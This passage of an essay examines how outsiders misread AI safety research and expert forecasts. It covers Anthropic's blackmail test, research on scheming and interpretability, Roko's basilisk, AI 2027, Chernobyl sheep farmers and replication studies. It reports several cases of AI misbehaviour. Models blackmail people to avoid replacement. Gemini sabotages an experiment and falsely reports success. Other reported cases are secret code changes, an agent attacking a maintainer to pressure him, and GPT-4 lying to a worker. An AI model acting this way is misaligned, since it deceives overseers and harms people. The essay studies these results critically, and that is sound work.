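The harder objection is that nobody has said which real situation the scenario stands for. Crash engineers know that cars hit walls, and roughly how fast. For the blackmail test to be similarly informative, there would have to be a real office where a model might receive emails like these, with no alternatives and hardly anything irrelevant in the inbox. Anthropic thought its exact scenarios unlikely but similar ones possible. An attacker might also write such emails to provoke a model, which seems more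 plausible than the original plot.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, argued in Lawfare in July 2025 that as AIs get better at pursuing goals, they will by default use any strategy that might work, including crime. The blackmail results don't establish such a default. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80 per cent of runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when only its replacement was at stake. A few other models rarely blackmailed in either version of the test.

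### Lessons from a chimp

Summerfield and his co-authors all worked at the AI Security Institute. They compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Scheming here means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want.

A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers and reporters were thrilled. Then Herb Terrace, a Columbia University psychologist who was training a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but used only give, me, eat, orange and you, most of them several times. Nim may simply have learned that signing a lot got him oranges.

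Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in some work on scheming. In their view, the researchers rely on striking anecdotes, leave out control conditions and don't say which duller explanation they are trying to rule out. The researchers also describe models as having beliefs and intentions, which the evidence may not justify. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

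Their review covers many studies and gives the blackmail test only one sentence. Its complaint about anecdotes applies fairly well to the system card, which gives the test three short paragraphs and one percentage, but much less to the June study, which had 100 runs per condition, a control version and published code. Its complaint about language applies to both. Anthropic wrote that models "calculated it as the optimal path", inferring a mental process from written reasoning that it elsewhere warned might be misleading.

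The most important omission was a mundane explanation. One obvious possibility was that the models were continuing a story about a cornered machine, and the June study did little to rule it out. Anthropic had raised a similar possibility, which it called Chekhov's gun, but only as a limitation near the end of the write-up.

An outsider could have fully understood either Anthropic's study or the critique and still not known what the field thought. A few hours of conversation with researchers would have helped, even though it would only have shown that they disagreed.

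### Anthropic's explanation

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues published Anthropic's account of the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They had considered whether safety training had rewarded the behaviour by accident, whether the behaviour had spread from training for other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat conversations, in which the model had no tools to misuse, such as an email account.

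The researchers suggest that when safety training gives no guidance, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits the idea that it was playing a character other than the one its safety training had shaped.

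So Anthropic has largely accepted the dull explanation, though it still treats the behaviour as a failure to fix. To test fixes, its researchers started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs across three tests, including the blackmail test. Training it on thousands of examples in which an AI declined a very similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in these a human user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

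News coverage simplified this account, and Anthropic contributed to the simplification. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company wrote in a post on X that the original cause was internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the same claim. The full report mentions science fiction as the likely source of the model's expectations, but its main finding concerns a gap in Anthropic's own training. Someone who read only the sentence on X would have blamed internet text without learning about that gap.

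The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) told readers that the 96 per cent figure was not a real-world rate. But it described the remedy as stories about AIs that behave well when cornered in the same way, although Kutasov and colleagues had stressed that their stories were not about blackmail or similar traps. Siddell (2026) went further in GB News's *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, claiming that the bot had turned evil from too much science fiction.

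### How much a zero is worth

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version of the report, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, three months before the Lords debate.

The first of these zeros, Haiku 4.5's, is the least informative. Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Willison also quotes Haiku 4.5's system card, in which Anthropic declined to report full results because the model had often written that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to show what it would do in a real emergency.

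Anthropic stopped training on such scenarios from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so the zeros from those models are better evidence. But newer models may have learned about the blackmail test from a year of articles about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose original training predated the June 2025 post.

Cooper and Velásquez (2026) found something similar in *Narration-of-Thought*, a study of a prompt that makes models consider everyone affected by a decision. They tried the released blackmail scenario on newer models and saw no blackmail even with ordinary prompts, so their own prompt had nothing to improve.

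Models can still misbehave in other scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in tests of newer models: secretly changing code, helping a user commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened next, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at a fictional version of its own company. It replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. One other model interfered secretly once. The remaining ten never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although most sometimes did so openly.

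These numbers need at least as much care as the 2025 ones. Lynch and colleagues searched for interesting failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they were working with, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They say that 20 runs are too few to rank models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test. But they published the transcripts, so an outsider can read what the models did instead of relying on selected quotations. That answers part of the complaint about anecdotes. One of them works at the AI Security Institute, which also produced *Lessons from a Chimp*.

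They also mention a real case. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's proposed change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. This is one incident, and far milder than the test, but in June 2025 Anthropic knew of no real cases.

### "Resolved"

Goldsmith also quoted Anthropic's chief executive as saying that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work, which was very different from an estimate Parliament had received earlier.

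People call a neural network a black box because its developers can see all the numbers inside it but mostly can't say what they mean. In a 2023 briefing to the US president, and later in a statement to the UK Parliament, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz dismissed this concern, writing that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the passage and the reactions to it. The page accompanies a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, so its writers had a strong motive to publicise an embarrassing claim by opponents of regulation, but the admissions they quote are damaging regardless of who collected them.

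Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to explain what happens inside models. He replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work".

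Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum and later conceded, when pressed, that it was untrue. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack, who was running an AI company. Carmack said he had not proofread the statement. He called the sentence "clearly incorrect" but added, "I don't care much about that issue". According to the page, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

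The firm did not say which advances it meant, so no one can check whether someone misread a particular paper. Andreessen Horowitz had a clear commercial motive, since it invests in AI companies and the sentence removed an argument for rules that might have cost them money. Whoever drafted the sentence may still have made an honest mistake, because a person who hopes a problem has gone away may read a modest advance as a solution. But people usually correct honest mistakes in evidence to a government once specialists object. The firm left the claim in place, which suggests that accuracy on this point was not a priority.

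Lack of immersion in the field explains very little about why the signers endorsed the claim. LeCun had spent decades in the field, and Carmack said he had signed without checking the sentence, not because he had misread any research. Lack of immersion matters more for the recipients. A member of Parliament reading a confident statement from a well-known firm couldn't tell from the text that interpretability researchers would find it absurd, though an email to any of them would have been enough to find out.

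### How far interpretability has come

The claim was absurd even though researchers had made some progress. In a demonstration from late 2024, researchers at the laboratory Transluce investigated why a small model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the parts that were most active when it answered had previously responded to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly.

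Newer tools turn a model's internal activity into readable text. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic has used one, called Natural Language Autoencoders, to investigate behaviour like the blackmail. Such a tool might eventually show whether a model recognised a test without writing that it had. Neither the 2025 study nor the later blackmail rates of zero could settle that question.

These successes are still partial. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of If Anyone Builds It, praised the Transluce demonstration but pointed out that the same fix would have been trivial in an ordinary five-line program. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's auditing methods could not yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose on its own to take catastrophic action.

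Three years after Andreessen Horowitz wrote its briefing to the president, the problem is still unresolved, though researchers can now do things that were impossible then. The 3 per cent figure is a poor guide to this progress, because nobody has a scale for measuring how much of a model people understand. The page on Andreessen Horowitz gives its own figure, less than a thousandth of what engineers knew about an old chess program, and openly admits that it wasn't calculated.

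### When the seller runs the test

An academic may gain a reputation by exaggerating a result, but a company describing its own model also has a product to sell. Quanta Magazine's essay suggests that frightening system cards are "the best advertising money can't buy", because a machine that schemes must be powerful. Its main example is OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4. OpenAI reported that the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and told the worker it was a person with poor eyesight. The historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated the story on television as evidence that AI can manipulate people.

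According to the essay, the testers had told the model to use TaskRabbit, given it an account and a false name, and intervened when it lost track of the task. OpenAI's system card left this out, so even a careful reader of the card would have been badly misled and would have needed the testers' notes to find out. Quanta Magazine later had to correct its description of how the testers had intervened, so even a writer who had seen the transcripts got part of the story wrong.

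The advertising theory fits Anthropic less well. Its researchers explained the forced choice in the system card, in the paragraph after the result, and reports of blackmail could also frighten customers and invite regulation. A company that publishes such tests risks bad publicity for its own model even if other models behave the same way. The headlines of May 2025 were about Claude because Anthropic had tested Claude. A month later, Gemini 2.5 Flash turned out to have the same blackmail rate in the main version of the test.

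Anthropic also released the code, so anyone with access to the models could rerun the scenario, as Cooper and Velásquez did. The explanation from 2026 is much harder to check. It depends on experiments that trained versions of Claude on different data, and only Anthropic has the unfinished models and most of the data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies might get different results. Outside researchers could try the method on a model that anyone can download, but if it failed there, Anthropic's account of Claude might still be correct.

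## Misreading forum writing on AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a public forum for people who want to reason better, and its members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI for most of its history. Its team also runs the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems safe, and posts there automatically appear on LessWrong. News articles link to LessWrong fairly regularly, so many people arrive without knowing how its members write.

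### What a newcomer misses

Forum members often state their beliefs as probabilities. In its guide for new users, LessWrong prefers "I think there's a 1% chance or lower" to "extremely unlikely". Such a figure expresses how sure one person feels and need not come from any calculation, though an outsider may mistake it for a measurement.

Rough notes and finished work appear side by side. Moderators check a new member's first post or comment, but mainly for whether it suits the site. They sort posts into personal blogposts, which can be about almost anything, and frontpage posts, which should be of lasting interest and try to explain rather than persuade. They also recommend about three posts a week. A reader who follows a link from a newspaper may not notice which kind of post she has reached.

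Votes are also easy to misunderstand. According to the LessWrong FAQ, an upvote means "I want to see more of this". Members whose own writing has earned many votes have more voting power, so a score of 100 usually represents fewer than 100 people. Comments have a separate vote for agreement, but posts don't, so a post can score highly because members found it interesting, even if they think it is wrong. Still, the score is some evidence of agreement. *Would it be possible to add a forum-wide search/sorting option for comments*, a proposal by one member, observes that high scores and agreement usually go together even where people can vote on them separately.

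Members admire people who admit mistakes, but the admission may be in a comment or in a post written a year later, so a reader who stops at the end of the original post will miss it. She may not find a summary of what everyone else thought, either, because under the forum's guidelines commenters are supposed to give their own view instead of stating the group's consensus. That probably makes for better arguments, but it discourages members from saying when almost nobody on the forum believes a claim, which is what an outsider most needs to know.

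### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who had known about it but not helped to create it. People called the argument Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put the hearer in danger.

The reasoning starts from a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so standard decision theory recommends it. But someone playing against an exact copy of herself knows that they will both make the same choice. She can only end up with $10 or $1, so she should cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory,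 which gives this answer.

Roko applied the idea to players who live at different times. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an account of the episode, calls them Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, who will exist later. If Alice can predict Bob perfectly, she knows whether he will punish her for failing to give him money, so his threat can affect her before he exists. Roko suggested that even a benevolent AI might make such a threat, because it would want people to create it as soon as possible. He concluded that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind.

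Other members mostly rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, punishing people for the past uses resources and brings it no benefit. A theory that allows cooperation across time does not require anyone to give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky later added that nobody knew enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position, even if they tried.

The argument lost credibility on the forum almost immediately. But Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had called Roko an idiot and warned readers, in capital letters, not to think about such blackmailers in detail. He then deleted the post and its replies and banned the subject for several years. Outsiders could see that Yudkowsky was alarmed, but could no longer read the replies from people who weren't.

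A few months later, an anonymous editor at RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopedia, wrote of LessWrong's members, "Yes they really do believe that." Editors there also thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's project, when he was attacking it. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022), a LessWrong member recalls that RationalWiki ranked high in Google's results, so journalists who looked up the forum found RationalWiki's version. In 2014 the magazine Slate wrote that at least some members accepted all the premises. According to the Alignment Forum's account, nobody who repeated this claim had offered any evidence beyond LessWrong's moderation.

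Details changed as the story spread. Roko wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's institute was having nightmares about the idea. According to a Slate report quoted by a commentator in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, Yudkowsky said Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* presents a different argument from Roko's, in which the choice is between making humanity obsolete and risking eternal punishment.

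Anyone who had access to Roko's post and thought he wanted people to fund the AI had made a reading error. Believing that LessWrong's members accepted his argument was a credibility error, and an outsider could hardly have corrected it by reading while the ban lasted. Much of the blame belongs to Yudkowsky, who has called his own reaction foolish.

Slate also came closer to the truth about Yudkowsky than his defenders sometimes admit. Its writer thought he had banned the topic because he considered the idea dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist. Yudkowsky himself says that Roko's version was obviously wrong but that the whole class of similar arguments "did strike me as potentially dangerous". The evidence that other members rejected the argument comes mainly from members themselves. One of them, Gwern, wrote that only a few people seemed to take it very seriously.

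### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is an imagined account of the next few years. In early 2027, AI systems come close to writing all of an AI company's code. They speed up AI research, which produces better systems, and within about a year the company has AI far beyond human ability. In one ending, companies and governments keep racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people stay in control. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. The scenario has its own website, but it follows the forum's style, with numbers for nearly everything.

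*AI 2027* openly said that "much of this is guesswork" and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable, asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". He suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that the team thought a slower outcome was about 80% likely.

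They set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the event has happened. His median later moved back, but they kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year, or mode. A median can be much later than the mode, as these invented numbers show:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
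|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 15% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46% | |

The most likely year here is 2027, but the median is 2030. Someone with these beliefs can call 2027 her best single guess and still think it 85 per cent likely to be wrong.

A detailed story also can't consist of the most likely event at every step. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, explained why in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Suppose something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include anything strange, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. So the authors included specific events they considered unlikely. Lifland recalled thinking there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that the AI would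 have the particular goals they gave it.

Some people described the scenario accurately. The host of Lawfare's podcast called it a "hypothetical narrative". Ross Douthat of the New York Times, interviewing Kokotajlo for Interesting Times, greeted him as "herald of the apocalypse", but told listeners only that a machine god "may" be with us by 2027.

### How the press covered the change of date

By January 2026 the team had a new forecasting model with later dates. The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) appeared on 6 January, and other outlets followed. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, AI ends humanity in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

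The authors replied in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They complained that several outlets had implied they were confident about 2027, and had compared their old mode with something closer to a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Reporters had also attributed the new model's displayed dates to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's assumptions. These are the two men's medians for artificial general intelligence:

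| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The reporters were right that both men now expected AGI later, but wrong to describe this as a failed prophecy. The two forecasters had revised estimates that were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out.

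Most of these were reading errors. The body of the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did mention that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* tried to correct the popular impression but mistakenly called 2027 "only a central estimate", when the medians were later. On TechCentral.ie, someone apparently added an "s" to "mid-2030", which moved humanity's end to "the mid-2030s".

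AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* made it easy to mistake 2027 for its authors' median forecast. The year is in the title, and the text describes the scenario as the authors' "best guess" and their goal as "predictive accuracy". It also uses the phrase "roughly our median guess" for how quickly AI would improve during 2027, which a hurried reader could take as a statement about the date. The authors admit that they had not reported the old medians or the new mode prominently. On 22 November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

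The 2027 date was outdated before most people saw it. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 in February 2025, but the scenario came out on 3 April with 2027 still in the title, partly because rewriting it would have been a lot of work. In May, six months before the explanatory note appeared, Vice-President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario, in an exchange quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*. Vance did not repeat the date, though. Asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also thought this was the central difficulty, so Vance seems to have understood that part well.

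A later revision brought the team's forecast closer to its original scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters estimated that events were moving about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would arrive roughly three to ten months late. The pace may not hold, because the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027. Still, a reader who remembers only the January headlines would expect a much longer delay.

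### Probabilities of catastrophe

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The best-known estimate is probably Geoffrey Hinton's. The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported that he put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

A speechwriter could easily turn this into "experts assess the risk of extinction at up to 20 per cent". That version turns one man into several experts, keeps only the top of his range, and leaves out the thirty years. The word "assess" also suggests that somebody did a study. A listener who concluded that the field agreed on a figure would be making a credibility error, because other prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, disagree with Hinton. Lord Goldsmith used a similarly unmeasured number in the Lords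 debate, the 3 per cent of AI's workings that people supposedly understand, but he said whose estimate it was.

Even a correctly attributed number can mislead if its conditions are missing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that anyone builds superintelligent AI in the next thirty years, and a 30 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Her probability of extinction from this cause is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent, but among people who take superintelligence for granted she may well say 30. Similarly, the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. If someone quoted the dates without that assumption, they would look like predictions of what companies and governments will do.

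Forum members don't always report their full opinion. A contributor to the EA Forum page *Broad Timelines* explains in a footnote that he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe if he gave little weight to other people's views. He does this to avoid a "deference cascade", in which people copy each other and their agreement looks like independent evidence. His median date is somewhat later once he takes other people's views into account. The habit is considerate among people who know about it, but an official who wants his best estimate may mistake the earlier date for it.

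These figures also go out of date quickly. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and 2031 in 2025. Some of the older figures are reconstructions. The team records Kokotajlo's 2018 median as 2070, but at the time he had stated only a 30 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the team thinks "maybe" implies something like 2070. His November 2020 figure was originally for a "point of no return", which need not be the same as AGI. A policy paper that quotes such a number should give the date, the event and the person's exact words, because few readers will know them.

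### When "misreading" is an excuse

Members of a forum can also use outsiders' mistakes to avoid answering their criticism. Yudkowsky complained that people who explained his motives for the ban had never passed an "Ideological Turing Test" on him. To pass, a critic has to state someone's views so well that a judge can't tell the critic from a real believer. Collins and Evans's test of a sociologist among physicists works similarly. Such tests measure fluency well, but a person can fail one and still be right that banning a subject was a mistake.

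A better check is to correct the critic's mistake and see whether the objection survives. Slate's worry about what LessWrong's members believed mostly disappears once a reader learns that they rejected Roko's argument. RationalWiki's later complaint survives, because by 2021 its article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, acknowledged that the forum's main contributors disclaimed the basilisk and argued that they still held the beliefs about superintelligence that it depended on. To answer that complaint, a defender would have to argue for those beliefs or show that they don't lead to Roko's conclusion.

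The same check works for *AI 2027*. If a critic objects only that the world won't end in 2027, the authors can fairly reply that they never predicted it would. Gary Marcus called the scenario a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Pointing to the authors' caveats would not answer him, because admitting uncertainty does not make an implausible chain of events plausible. Some forum members who knew what a mode was also thought that building the scenario around the most likely year was bound to mislead people.

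Readers can also judge a criticism by how the people criticized respond to it. When an outside critic criticized the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, the team first answered that his objections were too weak to shift its median much. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, some of which the critic had prompted. Even an outsider who could not follow the mathematics could have seen from this that the critic had understood the model.

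## When outsiders judge well and insiders badly

The critic who prompted corrections to the *AI 2027* forecasting model was not on the team that built it. In two cases famous among sociologists of science, outsiders achieved much more, and anyone who defends Collins's argument has to address both.

### Sheep and caesium

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, at first for three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains why scientists thought three weeks would be enough. A lamb gets rid of half the caesium in its body about every 12 days. Samples of Cumbrian lamb had contained 1,500 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive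 decay per second), and the limit was 1,000. Starting from 1,500, the level after t days should be

1,500 × (1/2)^(t/12),

which falls below the limit after about a week and reaches roughly 450 after three.

The calculation assumes that the lambs eat no more caesium. Scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as lowland clay does. But the hills are mostly acid peat, which leaves caesium free to move from soil to grass to lamb, year after year. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and it did not lift the last restrictions until June 2012.

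In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the British sociologist Brian Wynne draws on interviews with Cumbrian hill farmers whose grazing was contaminated with caesium. Scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would clean up the grazing by spreading it on plots of hillside and fencing sheep in. The farmers warned them that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. Every hill farmer knew how little of that grass there was, and one said the sheep would turn it into a desert within days.

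Farmers passed this knowledge on by word of mouth and apprenticeship, and nobody had written it down. On the subject of sheep, the scientists were the outsiders. Their worst mistake, about how long the caesium would last, was one that ecologists were qualified to catch. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had warned the government at the time and been ignored.

The case so far supports Collins, but the dispute over where the caesium came from fits his view less well. Many farmers suspected Sellafield, a nuclear site on the nearby coast where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Government scientists replied that they could identify the source from the ratio of caesium isotopes. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old fallout contains relatively little of it. Material from Chernobyl had about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, and material from Sellafield about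 ten times as much. The farmers couldn't dispute isotope ratios, so they went by the secrecy that had followed the fire and the fact that the same experts had already been confidently wrong about Chernobyl twice. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium they had measured came from Chernobyl. The rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests.

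Farmers who blamed Sellafield for everything were also wrong, but they were right to distrust a flat denial. They judged the specialists' credibility from outside the specialty, by looking at their track record. But they knew that record from thirty years of living nearby, and a newspaper reader in London would have known it much less well.

### Patients on the committee

In the other case, AIDS activists in the United States set out to change how researchers tested new drugs. By the mid-1990s, some were full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug development at the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

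*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four ways AIDS activists gained credibility in medical research. They learned the language and culture of medical science. They established themselves as the political representatives of patients. They combined ethical arguments with scientific ones, for instance by insisting that a drug trial is also medical care for its participants. And they took sides in researchers' existing disputes about method.

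The last of these is hard to do by reading alone. An activist has to know which disputes are still active and which researchers might welcome an ally, which is close to what Collins means by domain-specific discrimination. The activists also started with unusual advantages. Epstein points out that many of them came from gay communities that included doctors, scientists and nurses, who could explain to everyone else what the experts were saying. Political pressure also helped at times.

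Epstein measures success by credibility, which he defines as the capacity to win supporters for a claim and to be accepted as someone who can speak for science. A vote on a committee is excellent evidence of credibility, but weaker evidence that the activists were right about how to run a trial. His definition, like Collins's, leaves open whether they were right.

### Could anything refute the thesis?

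Collins accepts both cases and thinks such contributions can be immensely valuable, but he objects to calling the people who made them "lay experts". He calls them experience-based experts, meaning people who have the knowledge without the certificates. He also argues that people without qualifications are rarely in a good position to make technical contributions.

This reply could make the thesis impossible to disprove by letting Collins reclassify every successful outsider as an expert.

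Collins does have a defence. *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?* (Collins, 2018) defines an expert as someone whom a specialist group has socialised, whether or not the group is right. By this definition, astrologers have expertise, and two physicists who contradict each other can be equally expert. An observer can therefore classify the farmers by asking how they learned about sheep, before finding out whether they were right about the fences. They learned by apprenticeship, so Collins can call them experts without relying on hindsight.

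It is harder to say how much contact is enough. Mbeki's few meetings with scientists did not make him an expert and the activists' meetings apparently did, but nobody had said in advance how many it would take. Collins measures fluency instead, with a test he calls an imitation game, which he has taken twice himself. The first time, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and another physicist in the field seven questions. Nine more physicists then read the answers. Seven couldn't tell which were Collins's, and the other two picked him as the physicist.

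The second time, in 2015, more people answered. Markers gave each of eight answers between one and four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
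| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists did only slightly better than the social scientists. The best of them told Collins that he had relied on seminars, papers he had read for committees, and articles at the level of *Scientific American*. So a professional scientist was relying on something close to primary source knowledge. The ordinary social scientists gave everyone about the same mark, and Collins concludes from this that all experts look alike to the public.

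These are tiny groups, and the questions were about detectors and signals, not whom to believe. But they show how someone might refute Collins. A tester could ask people who had learned a field entirely from documents which of its papers specialists ignore. If they answered about as well as people who had spent years in the field, immersion would not be necessary. Allan Franklin learned mostly from print that physicists had dropped Weber's claims, which is some evidence against Collins, though a historian of physics is hardly a typical reader.

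### Guessing which findings will hold up

Laypeople have done surprisingly well at a related task, predicting whether a social-science finding will hold up when the experiment is repeated. In the 2010s, large teams of researchers repeated well-known experiments in psychology and other social sciences, and many of the original findings did not reappear. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict the outcome for 27 of these studies. They were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was.

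Fourteen of the 27 findings held up, so someone who predicted success every time would have scored 52 per cent. Against that, 59 per cent is a modest achievement, about two extra correct answers out of 27. The crowd did much better than its average member. In *Preprint*, a synopsis of an earlier version, Hoogeveen and colleagues sorted the studies by how confident people were on average:

| Group verdict | Studies | Held up | Failed |
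|---|---|---|---|
| Will replicate | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| No clear verdict | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Will not replicate | 4 | 0 | 4 |

When the crowd had a clear opinion, it was right 13 times out of 14. But it had no clear opinion on nearly half the studies, and some of its members had seen how strong the evidence was.

This is good evidence against the idea that outsiders can't judge research at all. It is weaker evidence about reading papers, because the participants read only short, plain descriptions of the studies, written by the researchers. In one study, people felt worse after comparing themselves with somebody whom everyone respected and liked. The crowd expected that finding to hold up, and it was the only one in the top ten that failed. The participants were a little like the sheep farmers, since they could draw on a lifetime's experience of envy, which they couldn't do with a subject like neutrinos.

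A result can also replicate whether or not specialists believe it, so the 233 participants might have predicted every replication correctly without knowing what psychologists thought of the studies.

Hoogeveen and colleagues also concluded that counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. But distrusting every surprising claim is an unreliable rule. It would have led readers to doubt that an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture, which was surprising but true, and it would have missed the best-known bad paper on AI of recent years, which sounded reasonable.

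### The paper that economists loved

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a preprint about the effect of AI on scientific discovery. He reported that a large American company had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists who looked for new materials. According to the preprint, they discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents with the tool, and the most talented scientists benefited most.

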